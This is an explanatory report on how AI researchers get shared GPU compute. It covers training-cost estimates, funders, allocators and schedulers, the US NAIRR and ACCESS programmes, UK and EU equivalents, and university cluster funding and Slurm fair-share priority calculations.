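# How compute budgets and control of shared computers shape AI research

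## What is shared research compute, and who controls it?

Compute is the processing capacity used to train, test or run AI systems. Large AI companies own it or rent it in bulk. Most university researchers can't do either, so they use shared research compute. They apply for time on a machine that a public agency or their university bought, and that a computing centre runs for hundreds or thousands of other users.

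The most important hardware for AI is the GPU (graphics processing unit), a processor that does many calculations at once. Several GPUs sit in one server, or node, and a fast network links the nodes into a cluster so that one job can use many of them. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC), for example, won funding for ten more nodes in its cluster Bridges-2, each with eight of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Usage is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour, whether or not the user keeps it busy. If a job reserves 100 nodes at NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing centre, but runs on only one, NERSC still counts all 100 nodes as used. An allocation grants a project a stated number of hours for a stated period.

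Much of that time goes to training, the computation that produces a model. A language model starts out as a very large set of random numbers. Training software repeatedly feeds it text, measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The finished numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters. They are stored in a file that a lab can copy and take elsewhere. Serving a model means keeping its weights loaded on GPUs so that people can use it, which occupies those GPUs for as long as the service runs.

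Universities have the least of this hardware and are falling further behind. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the machines of more than 50 leading institutions with those of national laboratories and industry. It estimates annual growth at about 18% for university clusters, 43% for the national systems and 78% for industry.

### What one model costs in GPU-hours

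Suppose a university lab wants to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens of text. A standard estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.9 × 10²¹ operations

If each GPU does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the job takes about 1.5 × 10⁷ GPU-seconds, or 4,100 GPU-hours. Four GPUs running continuously would take 43 days.

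Each of those inputs is an assumption. The speed is based on the H100, which can in theory do 989 × 10¹² operations a second but in practice spends much of its time waiting for data. The speed used here is 40% of that peak, which is the useful output in a worked example from *MLSYSIM* (2026), a modelling tool for machine-learning hardware.

The amount of text follows a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which goes back to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The rule is approximate. For a 10-billion-parameter model, one method in that paper gives 220 billion tokens and another gives 410 billion. Developers now often use far more text per parameter than either method gives, because a small model with long training is cheaper to run afterwards. Google trained its Gemma-7B on 6 trillion tokens, according to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026).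 Training on that much text would take the lab's four GPUs five years.

The calculation also leaves out memory. Training stores several numbers for every parameter, commonly about 16 bytes in total, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 112 gigabytes, not counting the text. The H100s in Pittsburgh have 80 gigabytes each, so the lab would have to split the model across its GPUs, which would slow training somewhat.

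Training can take more compute than the formula predicts. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix sources of training data, reports its actual use of GH200s, which are closely related to the H100. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on 80 billion tokens took 1,700 GPU-hours, where the formula predicts about 1,330. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 32 billion tokens took 233, against a predicted 133. The experiments in the paper used about 34,000 GPU-hours, but the whole project used about 51,000, because a third of the compute went on preliminary work and failed jobs. A lab that requests only the estimated 4,100 GPU-hours will therefore probably run out before it finishes.

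### Down the chain of control

Between the lab and its 4,100 hours stand several people and offices, each with a different power over the project.

**The funder** pays for the machine. In the United States this is often the National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF's *Advanced Computing Systems & Services* programme, which stopped taking proposals for large machines in October 2024, offered $10 million to $20 million per machine and expected at least 90% of each machine to go to researchers nationwide through peer review. The lab may never deal with the officials who run that programme, but their decisions have the widest effect. They can decline to buy a machine, decline to renew the award, or change the operator. NSF's *Transitioning NCAR-Wyoming Supercomputing Center operations* announced a change of operator for a climate-research machine.

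A funder's rules can also affect individual users' access. In July 2025, NSF issued new guidance on research security. ACCESS, the NSF-backed programme that allocates time on many US academic machines, responded by terminating the accounts of users with ties to listed foreign entities. Retired and self-employed researchers kept their existing allocations but could no longer extend, exchange or add to them, so their access ends when those allocations run out.

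**The host institution** operates the machine. Its staff decide how long a job may run, how much a project may store and what counts as acceptable use, and they can suspend a project that breaks the rules. Under the *Shared Storage Usage Policy* of the US government's National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a project that exceeds its storage limit first loses priority in the queue. After seven days its jobs, including any training runs, stop until it clears the excess.

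A host can also withdraw the whole machine. The University of Delaware took its DARWIN cluster out of the national pool on 1 October 2025. Four months earlier, ACCESS (2025) had told project leaders to move their data and transfer their unused hours. Users in that position keep the value of their grant but have to move their work to another system.

**The allocator** decides how many hours the project gets. It can refuse a request or grant part of it. For the largest ACCESS requests, a panel of volunteer experts judges merit without considering how much time is available. If the panel recommends more than the machines can supply, ACCESS staff and the hosts reduce the awards using a formula that cuts large ones more than small ones and favours projects with NSF grants. The panel meets twice a year, so a refusal delays a project by about six months. But the cuts can be mild. In the round that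 closed in September 2024, ACCESS gave the average project 90% of what it had asked for.

The lab's project would probably be one of the smaller ones, which get up to half their limit at first and the rest after a progress report. These projects also need a second approval that newcomers may not expect. ACCESS awards them credits, which the lead researcher must exchange for hours on a particular machine. The machine's host may approve, modify or decline the exchange, so a lab can be awarded credits and still be unable to use them.

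ACCESS projects lose any hours they have not used by the end of the allocation period, and some allocators take hours back sooner. In 2026–27, one of the Department of Energy's programmes for large projects takes half the remaining balance from any project that has used less than a quarter of its hours by 1 March, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*. Project leaders get two weeks' warning and can ask for an exemption, but the rule is hard on teams that spend the autumn cleaning their data. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* explains the reason for a similar rule. Many projects start slowly while others run out early, and moving hours between them keeps the machine busy and shortens the queues late in the year.

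**The scheduler** is the software that decides which waiting job runs next. An allocation normally lets a project join the queue but doesn't reserve hardware for it. Dan Stanzione, director of the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), reports in *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* (2026) a new job every 7.5 seconds on the centre's four largest systems, which run essentially full all year. Users complain most often about waiting time. Stanzione estimates that ending the wait would take 80,000 servers and $2 billion in hardware.

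TACC also stops every job after 48 hours, which is another of the top five complaints. Under that limit, the lab's 43-day run becomes 22 separate jobs. Each job has to save its progress before it ends, and the next may have to queue again. Even if no request were refused, an average wait of twelve hours between jobs would add about ten days to the run.

The host's staff write the rules that the scheduling software applies. These include fair-share, which lowers the priority of groups that have recently used more than their share, and preemption, which lets an urgent job interrupt a running one. Staff also decide what happens to a project with no hours left. At NERSC, such a project can still submit jobs free of charge, but they get the lowest priority on the system, so service is slow and uncertain.

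**The lead researcher**, usually a professor, divides the grant among students and staff. At NERSC, each member gets a number of hours or a percentage of the total. A student who goes over this limit can't charge more jobs to the project until the professor or a deputy raises it. Other hosts, such as the research cloud Jetstream2, do not set limits for individual users. Jetstream2's *Quotas* page suggests that lead researchers use informal rules or a talk about etiquette instead. One careless student could then tie up resources the whole group needs.

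Students have little recourse in either arrangement. Lead researchers can appeal to ACCESS if they think a panel has treated them unfairly, but a student whose professor has given the hours to someone else has no similar process. Since the 2025 changes, any one project member, including a student, blocks all of the project's new requests if their email address does not match their institution.

### Why a machine that someone has paid for can still close

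Everyone in this chain depends on the machine staying on, but the money to run it is usually separate from the money to buy it. A capital budget pays for the purchase, while an operating budget covers electricity, floor space, network links, repair contracts, and the staff who maintain the system and answer users' questions.

In its 2024 call, NSF required applicants to keep operating and support costs out of the budget for buying the machine and to estimate them elsewhere in the proposal. NSF would consider paying those costs through a later supplement or a separate proposal. It expected them to be up to 15% of the purchase price a year. For a $20 million machine, that is up to $3 million a year, or $15 million over five years. Electricity may be a small part of operating costs. In the *MLSYSIM* example, 512 H100s cost $15.4 million to buy and about $190,000 a year to power at Québec's low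 prices.

Bridges-2 shows how this arrangement works. NSF gave PSC $10 million to build the machine, which entered service in 2021, and later $4.9 million for the new GPU nodes. PSC reports that two further grants totalling $3,999,998 then paid for two extra years of operation, to 30 September 2027. Without them, nobody would have been funded to run the machine during those years. The grants come to about $2 million a year, or 13% of what the hardware cost.

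New Mexico bought a supercomputer, Encanto, for $11 million in 2008, but its operator later ran short of money to run it. According to a review for the New Mexico Legislature, officials had asked for $20 million for the first year, including running costs, and lawmakers had appropriated $14 million under a plan for the non-profit operator to support itself. A new governor called the machine a "symbol of excess", and the operator received no new state funding after 2010. Then its largest customer collapsed, owing it $934,000. By July 2012 the state was preparing to repossess the machine because the operator could not pay its bills or carry out upkeep, as the Associated Press reported in *NM on verge of repossessing state's supercomputer* (2012). The state put the operator's debt at nearly $1.25 million and the operator put it at $421,000, both small sums compared with the purchase price.

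Scientists still wanted the Encanto supercomputer, and the director of the University of New Mexico's computing centre said the centre was turning researchers away for lack of capacity. But no buyer would take the whole machine because it was expensive to run, and by December three universities were proposing to share out 16 of its 28 racks, according to the Associated Press' *NM supercomputer could get parceled out* (2012).

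Capital funding can also fall through, since funders often pay it in yearly instalments. NSF awarded TACC's parent, the University of Texas, $457 million for a new computing centre, and construction was under way when the White House proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half. The building "could potentially just stay a shell", Stanzione said in Axios' *Scoop* (2025). But by November 2025 officials said the project was moving ahead at full speed, according to Axios' *University of Texas beefs up supercomputing* (2025). By the following spring, about 1,500 of the roughly 4,000 GPUs for the centre's first machine, Horizon, had arrived. The university would have struggled to replace the federal money if it had stopped, since its own base budget for TACC in 2025 was $2.4 million, compared with $90 million from federal agencies.

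## How do researchers get time on national AI computers?

American researchers usually get time on publicly funded machines through one of two national programmes: ACCESS, which is open to every field of science, or the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which only accepts work that involves AI. NSF leads NAIRR with 13 other federal agencies taking part, and companies contribute hardware, software and credits.

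NAIRR is a catalogue of machines and services that other organisations own, rather than a computer itself. Researchers apply for all of them through one process. In January 2026 the catalogue included Microsoft's cloud, access to commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and GPUs at university centres such as PSC and TACC, according to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026). ACCESS also gives out time on some of the same university machines.

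NSF launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. By September 2026 it had supported more than 800 research projects, MeriTalk reported.

### Who can apply, and for how long

A NAIRR project must have an AI component, and everyone on it must work through an eligible organisation that is physically in the United States. Universities, non-profits and government agencies qualify, as do start-ups and small businesses with federal grants, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a page from the Argonne national laboratory's computing centre. Applicants need an email address from their institution, but they don't need to be US citizens, except on a few restricted machines. Researchers who get time must make their results openly available, and NAIRR lists each lead researcher and award on its website.

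Most labs will choose between a start-up project and a research project. A start-up project lasts up to three months and uses one machine or service, up to a cap. The lab fills in an online form, can attach one page of explanation, and should hear back within two weeks. A research project lasts up to twelve months and needs a proposal of up to three pages. (Under NAIRR Pilot's 2024 *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*, research projects were supposed to finish within six months.) Teachers can request time for a course through a third track. A fourth, for "deep partnerships", pairs researchers with a company, and the deadlines and terms vary by partnership.

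NAIRR also publishes a list of priority topics, which has changed since the pilot began. The priorities in the call that opened in May 2024 included AI safety, reliability, security and privacy, along with cancer treatment and climate. A newer list, in use by September 2025, covers interpretability, security and trust, adds automation and autonomy in scientific work, and drops cancer and climate. A funder can steer research this way without refusing anyone outright. A climate lab can still apply, since NAIRR may "secondarily" consider projects outside the list, and the lab could present its work as AI for scientific discovery.

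### The three-page proposal

The proposal has four parts: the scientific goal, the estimate of compute and storage, the support the team needs, and the team's experience. The goal and the estimate get about a page each. Applicants attach references and CVs separately.

Researchers who write a request for computer time as if it were a grant application tend to do badly. Dahan and colleagues list writing in "grant proposal language" among the common pitfalls, because reviewers are judging whether the work is ready to run, whether the method is feasible, and whether the team needs what it has asked for. Applicants can cite earlier peer review or an existing grant as evidence that the science is sound. Other pitfalls are ignoring the required outline, asking for a scale of computing that the team has never handled, and failing to show how the computing plan leads to the number of hours requested.

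Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, use realistic extracts to show what reviewers object to. In one weak extract, a robotics team asks for 18,000 node-hours on a TACC machine with four GPUs per node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. To support the request, the team cites past experiments that took about 1,000, 500 to 800, about 2,000, and 1,500 to 1,800 GPU-hours, which total about 5,600 at most. The team doesn't explain the gap, which could reflect plans to repeat the experiments about a dozen times. It also asks for 40 terabytes of storage for datasets that total about 10.

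Michael and Middelkoop comment that the reviewer is in effect grading a maths problem, so every step has to make sense. They rate another request as excellent because a reader can follow the sum. That team had already trained its model once, on an older GPU, in about 500 GPU-hours, and its own tests showed that an H100 was twice as fast. It plans 200 training runs across four tasks:

200 runs × 250 H100-hours = 50,000 GPU-hours

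The number of runs is still a guess, but the reviewer can see it and cut it if it looks too high.

In a third extract, the applicants request credits to use OpenAI's GPT-4o in a public data service with about a million users a month. They expect to process 50 million tokens of input a month at $5 per million and 75 million tokens of output at $15 per million. Michael and Middelkoop call this extract excellent too, although the applicants calculate the monthly bill as $1,335 instead of $1,375. Apparently a small error does no harm if the method is clear. The team's bigger problem is how to pay for the service when the credits run out after twelve months.

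Applicants must also convert their estimate into the provider's units, which may be GPU-hours, node-hours, tokens, credits or dollars. In one classroom example, 150 students each need a GPU for 20 hours, or 3,000 GPU-hours in total. Jetstream2 counts each hour on the size of GPU they need as 32 units, so the total becomes 96,000 units.

The lab from the previous section, with its model of 7 billion parameters, could use a start-up project to check its textbook estimate of 4,100 GPU-hours, which assumes that each GPU processes about 34 million tokens an hour. If each GPU processed only 27 million in a short test on the real machine, the training run would need about 5,200 GPU-hours. If preliminary work and failed jobs then took a third of the total, as they did for *LinMix*, the lab should ask for about 7,800 GPU-hours, nearly double the textbook estimate. A reviewer could check every step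 of this calculation.

NAIRR exists partly for researchers who have no large machine of their own, yet reviewers look for experience at a scale similar to the proposed work. Start-up projects also help newcomers here by giving them a small test to show reviewers. That test can't prove that they could manage a job a hundred times bigger, so teams that already have good access to compute keep some advantage.

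### From proposal to first job

Researchers can apply at any time. NAIRR reviews research proposals about once a month, with a soft deadline on the 15th, and at least two reviewers read each one. A matching committee, which includes a representative from every provider, then decides which machine or service each successful project will use. The committee can change the amount a project receives or move the project to another machine if a reviewer suggested it or the first choice is full.

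Unlike ACCESS, NAIRR involves the hosts before it announces an award, so a successful lab should know from the start which host's resources it will use. But this also means more people see the proposal, including staff of the companies that contribute resources. An applicant who wants only government-funded machines can ask NAIRR to hide the proposal from those companies. This could matter to a lab that has an unpublished idea or plans to test a contributor's products.

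NAIRR promises a decision within three months, and setting up accounts takes another one to three weeks. The process was meant to be faster in the 2024 call, when, according to ALCF's page, applicants who submitted by the 15th would get a decision by the end of the same month. A newcomer who waits two weeks for a start-up award, uses all three months of it and only then submits a full proposal could now take seven months to get from the first form to the main training run. Dahan and colleagues nevertheless tell applicants to submit only when they are ready to use the resources immediately.

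The lead researcher files brief progress reports during the project and a final report at the end. A team that needs more time on the machine can request a supplement through a similar process. Teams can also hold several awards at once.

Dahan and colleagues don't mention any mid-year cut for teams that are slow to start. NAIRR relies on the twelve-month limit, though individual hosts may have their own rules. The Department of Energy's centres are stricter. Under a formula that NERSC published in 2025, a project that fell behind its plan in the first quarter lost half the shortfall. For example, a project with 1,000 node-hours that planned to use 250 in that quarter but used only 50 lost 100.

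### From pilot to permanent service

In 2020 Congress passed a law telling NSF and the White House science office to set up a task force to study whether NAIRR was feasible and how to run it. The task force finished in April 2023, and the pilot started nine months later. On 1 September 2026 NSF announced an Operations Center to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, with TACC as its partner, and NSF is paying $35 million over five years, according to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026).

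The center's job is mostly coordination. It will run a single national web portal, support and train users, set up a forum for their complaints and suggestions, and bring together the agencies, universities and companies that supply resources. UC San Diego's list of the center's tasks doesn't mention buying GPUs or choosing which projects get time, but it does include taking over "appropriate functions" from the pilot, which could include reviewing proposals. If so, two centers that host NAIRR machines would also run the competition for time on them.

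The award, $7 million a year, is small next to what NAIRR gives out. During the pilot phase, Microsoft committed $20 million in cloud credits and NVIDIA committed $24 million in computing, according to NSF. The center can coordinate such companies but has no stated power to make them keep giving. In January 2026, the NAIRR catalogue listed NVIDIA's, Amazon's and Google's clouds as "on pause". Some contributions are also limited to particular subjects. Anthropic offered access to its Claude model for ten researchers working on climate change, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. A company's offer can therefore support research on a topic after it leaves the official list of priorities, for as long as the company is interested.

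NAIRR still had no permanent status in law in September 2026, MeriTalk reported, although a bipartisan group of senators had reintroduced a bill that year to establish it. NSF has run the programme without such a law since 2024, but it could also wind the programme down, or lose the money for it, without Congress repealing anything. The White House's proposed cuts to NSF make that a real risk.

NSF is also trying to get more machines built outside the big national centres. In August 2026 it announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. According to NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs*, the hubs will connect researchers to new computers paid for partly by state governments, research institutions, companies and philanthropists. Georgia Tech's new national machine, Nexus, had $20 million from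 NSF, so $100 million would pay for only about five like it, with nothing left for training staff and students. The partners are supposed to provide the rest of the money. Relying on them could favour states that already have rich universities and willing donors, unless NSF takes this into account when it picks the winners.

The number of researchers who rely on shared computing and the cost of the hardware are both rising faster than public investment, according to *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*, a 2026 National Academies study that NSF commissioned. The study's committee advises NSF to concentrate on what researchers most need and can't get from their own institutions, and to form more partnerships with other agencies and vendors.

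### Has NAIRR changed its name?

Some recent documents describe NAIRR in terms of "Super Intelligence". The phrase comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in websites, reports and other official communications. The order doesn't require changes to existing grants or contracts, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, so the Operations Center's award can stay as it is.

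The programme seems to have kept its name so far. NSF has retitled its main AI page *Super Intelligence*, but the page still lists the "National AI Research Resource Pilot". In November the chip company SambaNova (2026) announced an expansion of the equipment that TACC uses to run AI models for researchers. Its press release uses both "NAIRR Super Intelligence Infrastructure for Science" and "NAIRR" for the programme. NSF says it is still updating its wording, so more variants may appear, but only the search terms have changed for applicants.

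### ACCESS, and who uses the national machines

A lab whose work doesn't involve AI, or that can't wait for NAIRR's monthly review, can apply to ACCESS without first having a research grant. ACCESS has four tiers, Explore, Discover, Accelerate and Maximize, and those that offer more computer time require more paperwork. An Explore request needs little more than a description of the project and suits a first attempt or a test. A Maximize request is a full proposal, which goes to the twice-yearly panel.

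New machines continue to become available. Georgia Tech opened its Nexus supercomputer in October 2026, and researchers apply for time on it through ACCESS, but it will also support NAIRR, according to CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer*.

The NSF award that pays for ACCESS is due to end in 2027. Stanzione, whose centre is helping to run the NAIRR Operations Center, says the Operations Center will help create a single service for bringing NSF's resources to researchers. That might mean merging ACCESS and NAIRR, or just giving them a shared website. A lab planning a project for 2028 can't yet know which office it will apply to. Researchers outside AI have more at stake, because a combined programme built around NAIRR could put them behind AI projects in the queue.

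National programmes are meant to help researchers whose own universities can't afford large machines. ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions, and both programmes have users in all 50 states, but a small share of universities accounts for most of the use. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) report that researchers at R1 universities, the US category for those that do the most research, made up about 71% of users and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time from 2014 to 2023. The paper's analysis of research spending covers 146 R1 universities, a number equal to about 7% of the institutions ACCESS has served.

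That comparison overstates the unfairness, since R1 universities also employ a large share of the people who need a supercomputer. If 71% of users took 75% of the time, the average R1 user got only about 1.2 times as much as the average user elsewhere. So most of the gap comes from how many people from each group use the machines, and little from how much time each user gets. Bringing in more users from smaller institutions would therefore narrow the gap more than making awards to those institutions more generous.

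Allen and Taufer suggest several reasons why people don't apply. Preparing a request takes time, which is scarce for a professor with a heavy teaching load and no office to help with proposals. Some may not know that the programmes exist or how to use them. Spending also differs, even among R1 universities. In states that NSF classes as getting little federal research funding, the median R1 university spent $6.1 million on computing research in 2024, against $14.9 million in other states. This doesn't prove why any particular researcher doesn't apply, and Allen and Taufer call for surveys and interviews to test their explanations.

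The usage figures also stop just before NAIRR began, and its three-page proposals and two-week start-up awards might have attracted different users. The claim that NAIRR has reached all 50 states doesn't establish this, because one project in each state would make it true. A breakdown of NAIRR's users and hours by type of institution would be much better evidence.

### Britain and Europe

Britain's national AI programme has fewer machines than NAIRR, but one of them is very large. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel GPUs. The university machines in NAIRR's January 2026 catalogue had about 1,360 H100s and GH200s between them, plus a larger number of older GPUs, and also served other users. The American total will rise substantially as TACC's Horizon comes into service. The British government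 has committed £1 billion to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030.

Applicants to AIRR choose one of three routes, which OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) sets out:

| Route | Who it is for | GPU-hours | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users from universities or industry | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | UK-registered small and medium-sized organisations developing AI products | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
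| Innovator | Larger research partnerships | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months |

All the work must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. Free compute for a company counts as state support, so subsidy law also applies. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, invites applications for computer time on the government's behalf.

These grants are shorter than NAIRR's, but they can be large. A Gateway award would cover the 7-billion-parameter model even at the cautious estimate of 7,800 GPU-hours, provided the lab had its data and code ready on the first day and kept about four GPUs busy for the whole three months. The largest Innovator award is enough to run 34 GPUs continuously for six months, which is less than 1% of Isambard-AI's capacity over that time.

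The routes leave a gap for mid-sized requests. If a university team needs 30,000 hours, its request is too large for Gateway and too small for Innovator, and Rapid Access is for businesses. The team would have to shrink the project, inflate it, or find computing time elsewhere. NAIRR doesn't have this gap, because research applicants there request a specific amount and justify it.

The European Union shares its computers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which it runs with its member states and several other countries. On most of these computers, EuroHPC awards a share of the time in proportion to what the EU paid, and the host country or group of countries awards the rest under its own rules. A researcher in a host country may therefore be able to apply to both for time on the same computer.

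EuroHPC's AI Factories are support centres attached to some of these machines, and they give priority to start-ups and smaller companies. Under the access rules EuroHPC introduced in 2025, a company could apply for a small "Playground" award to try things out, a "Fast Lane" award of up to 50,000 GPU-hours for up to three months, or a "Large Scale" award that could run for a year. Academic researchers had a separate call. NAIRR, by contrast, was set up mainly for researchers and teachers, and companies can use it only in some cases.

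## How do universities divide their own GPUs?

Many universities run their own clusters, and researchers who can get time on one avoid the long wait for a national award. Some universities want researchers to start there, such as the University of California, Riverside, where staff send large jobs to the campus cluster before any national one, according to UCR Research Computing's *Ursa Major Service Tiers & Allocation Guide*. Who gets time on a campus cluster depends mostly on who paid for the hardware and how staff set up the scheduler.

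### Who pays, and who gets priority

The most open arrangement is a free central service. The University of Manitoba doesn't charge its academics to use its cluster, Grex, and invites professors to apply for computing time and storage each year, according to its *UManitoba HPC (Grex) resource allocation call 2025-2026* (2025). This favours people without grants, such as new lecturers, although students still need a professor to apply on their behalf.

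When computing time is free, only the wait in the queue limits demand. Columbia University's free and teaching tiers had about 1,100 accounts on two dedicated nodes, according to its *Minutes SRCPAC Meeting Spring 2026* (2026). Insomnia, one of the university's clusters, has 92 nodes, according to the *SRCPAC Spring 2026 Deck* (2026). Until 2016, the University of Kentucky paid for its whole supercomputer and let all its researchers use it. It then began asking laboratories to buy nodes because more departments wanted time and some needed new kinds of hardware, according to its *Condo Model*.

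A free service is also vulnerable to budget cuts. American universities often fund it partly from overhead, a percentage they add to research grants to cover shared costs. Recent proposals to cap overhead at 15% would substantially shrink many computing budgets, according to *Models for Sustainability and Strategic Advancement of Institutional Research Computing and Data* (2026), a paper from CASC, an association of more than 110 universities and computing centres.

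Other universities charge for use. Georgia Tech announced that it had switched from charging researchers for a fixed capacity to charging them only for what they use. It also waived overhead on those charges. US grant rules generally let universities add overhead to service fees but not to equipment purchases, so without a waiver, buying a server may be cheaper for a lab than renting time on one.

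Charging by use suits a funded lab with irregular needs, which can pay for one busy month instead of owning GPUs all year. But it shuts out people without grants unless the university gives some time away. South Dakota State University's *HPC Cluster Resource Allocation and Cost Recovery Model* offers 800 free units a month for coursework, workshops and exploratory projects. Riverside charges each lab a flat $1,000 a year, which is cheap for a heavy user but expensive for someone who wants to try one idea.

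After Georgia Tech introduced new charges for its cluster, use rose and waiting times fell, according to *Phoenix*, a paper on the project. But the university had also bought new hardware and moved to a new data centre, so the charges may explain little of the improvement.

Charges often don't cover the full cost. CASC advises universities to fund the basic service themselves and charge mainly for extras such as reserved capacity. Washington University in St. Louis sells such reservations, and a lab pays for the whole period even if it doesn't use the nodes, according to WashU RIS's *Unveiling Innovation*.

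Under the condo model, laboratories buy nodes for a shared cluster and get priority on what they bought. Labs own the vast majority of the nodes in Stanford's Sherlock cluster, according to Stanford Research Computing's *Concepts*. An owner can use its nodes immediately. Other owners can run jobs there while the nodes are idle, but Slurm, the scheduling software, stops those jobs when the owner wants the nodes back. Researchers who own no nodes can use only the public ones. But the University of Utah lets anyone on its clusters use idle nodes as a guest, according to the University of Utah CHPC's *Slurm job preemption*. It also publishes how much owners use their nodes, so that guests can pick less busy ones.

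Condos let a cluster grow without a large central purchase. Sherlock grew from 120 nodes to more than 1,000 in less than three years. But condos favour labs with large grants. At UC San Diego, even a server without GPUs costs about $27,000 in 2026–27, according to SDSC's *TSCC Condo*, and eight H100s would cost around $240,000 at the prices in the *MLSYSIM* example. Owners also don't get full control of the machines they buy. At Stanford, they can't have administrator rights, bypass the scheduler or take parts out of the machine.

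A university can also reserve a cluster for one institute, which favours researchers who work on that institute's subject. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, has one of the largest clusters in academia. It uses a scheduler to share the cluster among its members and lend spare GPUs to everyone else.

### How Slurm orders the queue

Harvard, Utah and many other universities use Slurm, an open-source scheduler developed by the company SchedMD. Slurm gives each waiting job a priority by adding up several factors, including how long the job has waited, how big it is, and how much its group has used recently. Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the cluster's staff decide how many points it is worth.

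A sample configuration in SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* gives a job up to 10,000 points for fair-share and up to 1,000 for waiting time, reaching the full 1,000 after two weeks in the queue. Waiting can therefore make up for only a small difference in recent use. Staff who want something closer to first come, first served could reverse the two weights.

Slurm compares jobs by priority points only after checking whether a job can preempt others, whether it has a reservation, and which partition it is in. A partition is a named group of nodes with its own rules, and staff can rank one partition above another. An owner's job in a condo can therefore go ahead of a guest's even if the owner's lab has used far more than its fair share.

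### Fair-share in numbers

SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* gives the original formula for the fair-share factor:

F = 2^(−U/S)

U is a group's share of recent use, and S is the share staff have assigned to it. A group that has used exactly its share gets 0.5, and one that has used nothing gets 1.

Suppose a vision lab and a language lab each have half of a cluster, so S = 0.5 for both. The vision lab used 8,000 of the last 10,000 GPU-hours, and the language lab used 2,000.

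Vision lab: F = 2^(−0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.33

Language lab: F = 2^(−0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.76

When fair-share is worth 10,000 points, the language lab's jobs start about 4,300 points ahead of the vision lab's. The vision lab can still run jobs, because fair-share only changes the order of the queue. If the language lab has nothing waiting, the vision lab can fill the whole cluster.

Slurm gives older use less weight. Its default half-life is seven days, so the vision lab's 8,000 GPU-hours count as 4,000 after one week and 2,000 after two. This decay alone doesn't help the vision lab, because the language lab's total shrinks at the same rate. If neither lab runs anything for a week, their shares of recent use are still 80% and 20%.

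The order changes only if the language lab keeps working while the vision lab holds back. Suppose the language lab uses 5,000 GPU-hours that week, and count those new hours in full for simplicity:

| One week later | Vision lab | Language lab |
|---|---|---|
| Old use, after decay (GPU-hours) | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| New use (GPU-hours) | 0 | 5,000 |
| Share of recent use, U | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fair-share factor, F | 0.57 | 0.44 |

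The vision lab now goes first. A shorter half-life would make this happen sooner. With a half-life of one day, an idle user's past use loses 96.9% of its weight in five days, according to SchedMD's *User wise Fairshare configuration* (2025). A short half-life suits labs that work in bursts. A long one is better for labs that use a little all the time, because heavy users then take longer to recover their priority.

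Since version 19.05, released in 2019, Slurm has used a different method, Fair Tree, by default. Cox and Morrison presented it in *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm for Slurm* (2014) while working at Brigham Young University. According to SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm*, the method divides S by U and compares each group only with others at the same level. In the original example, the vision lab scores 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and the language lab scores 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, so Slurm ranks every member of the language lab above every member of the vision lab.

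The choice of formula can change which student goes first. If each lab has five members with equal shares, and one person did all of the language lab's computing, a vision student who has never run a job scores 0.33 under the classic formula, which counts part of the lab's use against each member. The language lab's heavy user scores 0.25, so the vision student goes first. Under Fair Tree, the heavy user goes first because the language lab as a whole has used less than its share.

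Fair Tree can also reverse the order of groups abruptly. In *Understanding fairshare factor*, Roche (2022) explained to another Slurm user why a group's score was jumping between 0.9 and 0.2. Only two groups were at that level, and they swapped places whenever one's recent use overtook the other's.

All these calculations depend on what staff count as use. By default, Slurm counts only time on ordinary processors (CPUs), so a job with one CPU core and eight GPUs counts the same as a job with one core and no GPUs. Arizona State University corrects for this by counting an A100 GPU as 25 cores, according to ASU Research Computing's *Slurm Fairshare Score*. Michigan State University now counts an old V100 as half of an H200, according to MSU ICER's *Tuning FairShare Priority Calculation* (2026). Its staff also found that moderate users' scores were falling to zero, which left them no better off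 than the heaviest users. Since a change in July 2026, a user's score reaches zero after about two days of using 40 GPUs.

### Limits, interruptions and saved work

Fair-share can't stop a lab from filling an empty cluster on Friday night with jobs that are still running on Tuesday. Most hosts therefore limit how much one person can use, or for how long. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Use the ORCHARD Cluster*, groups new to the cluster get one GPU for 30 minutes per job until they have shown that they can use it. Harvard Medical School caps the total time remaining on each user's running jobs at 1,800 GPU-hours, so one person could use 75 GPUs for a day, or four for nearly 19 days.

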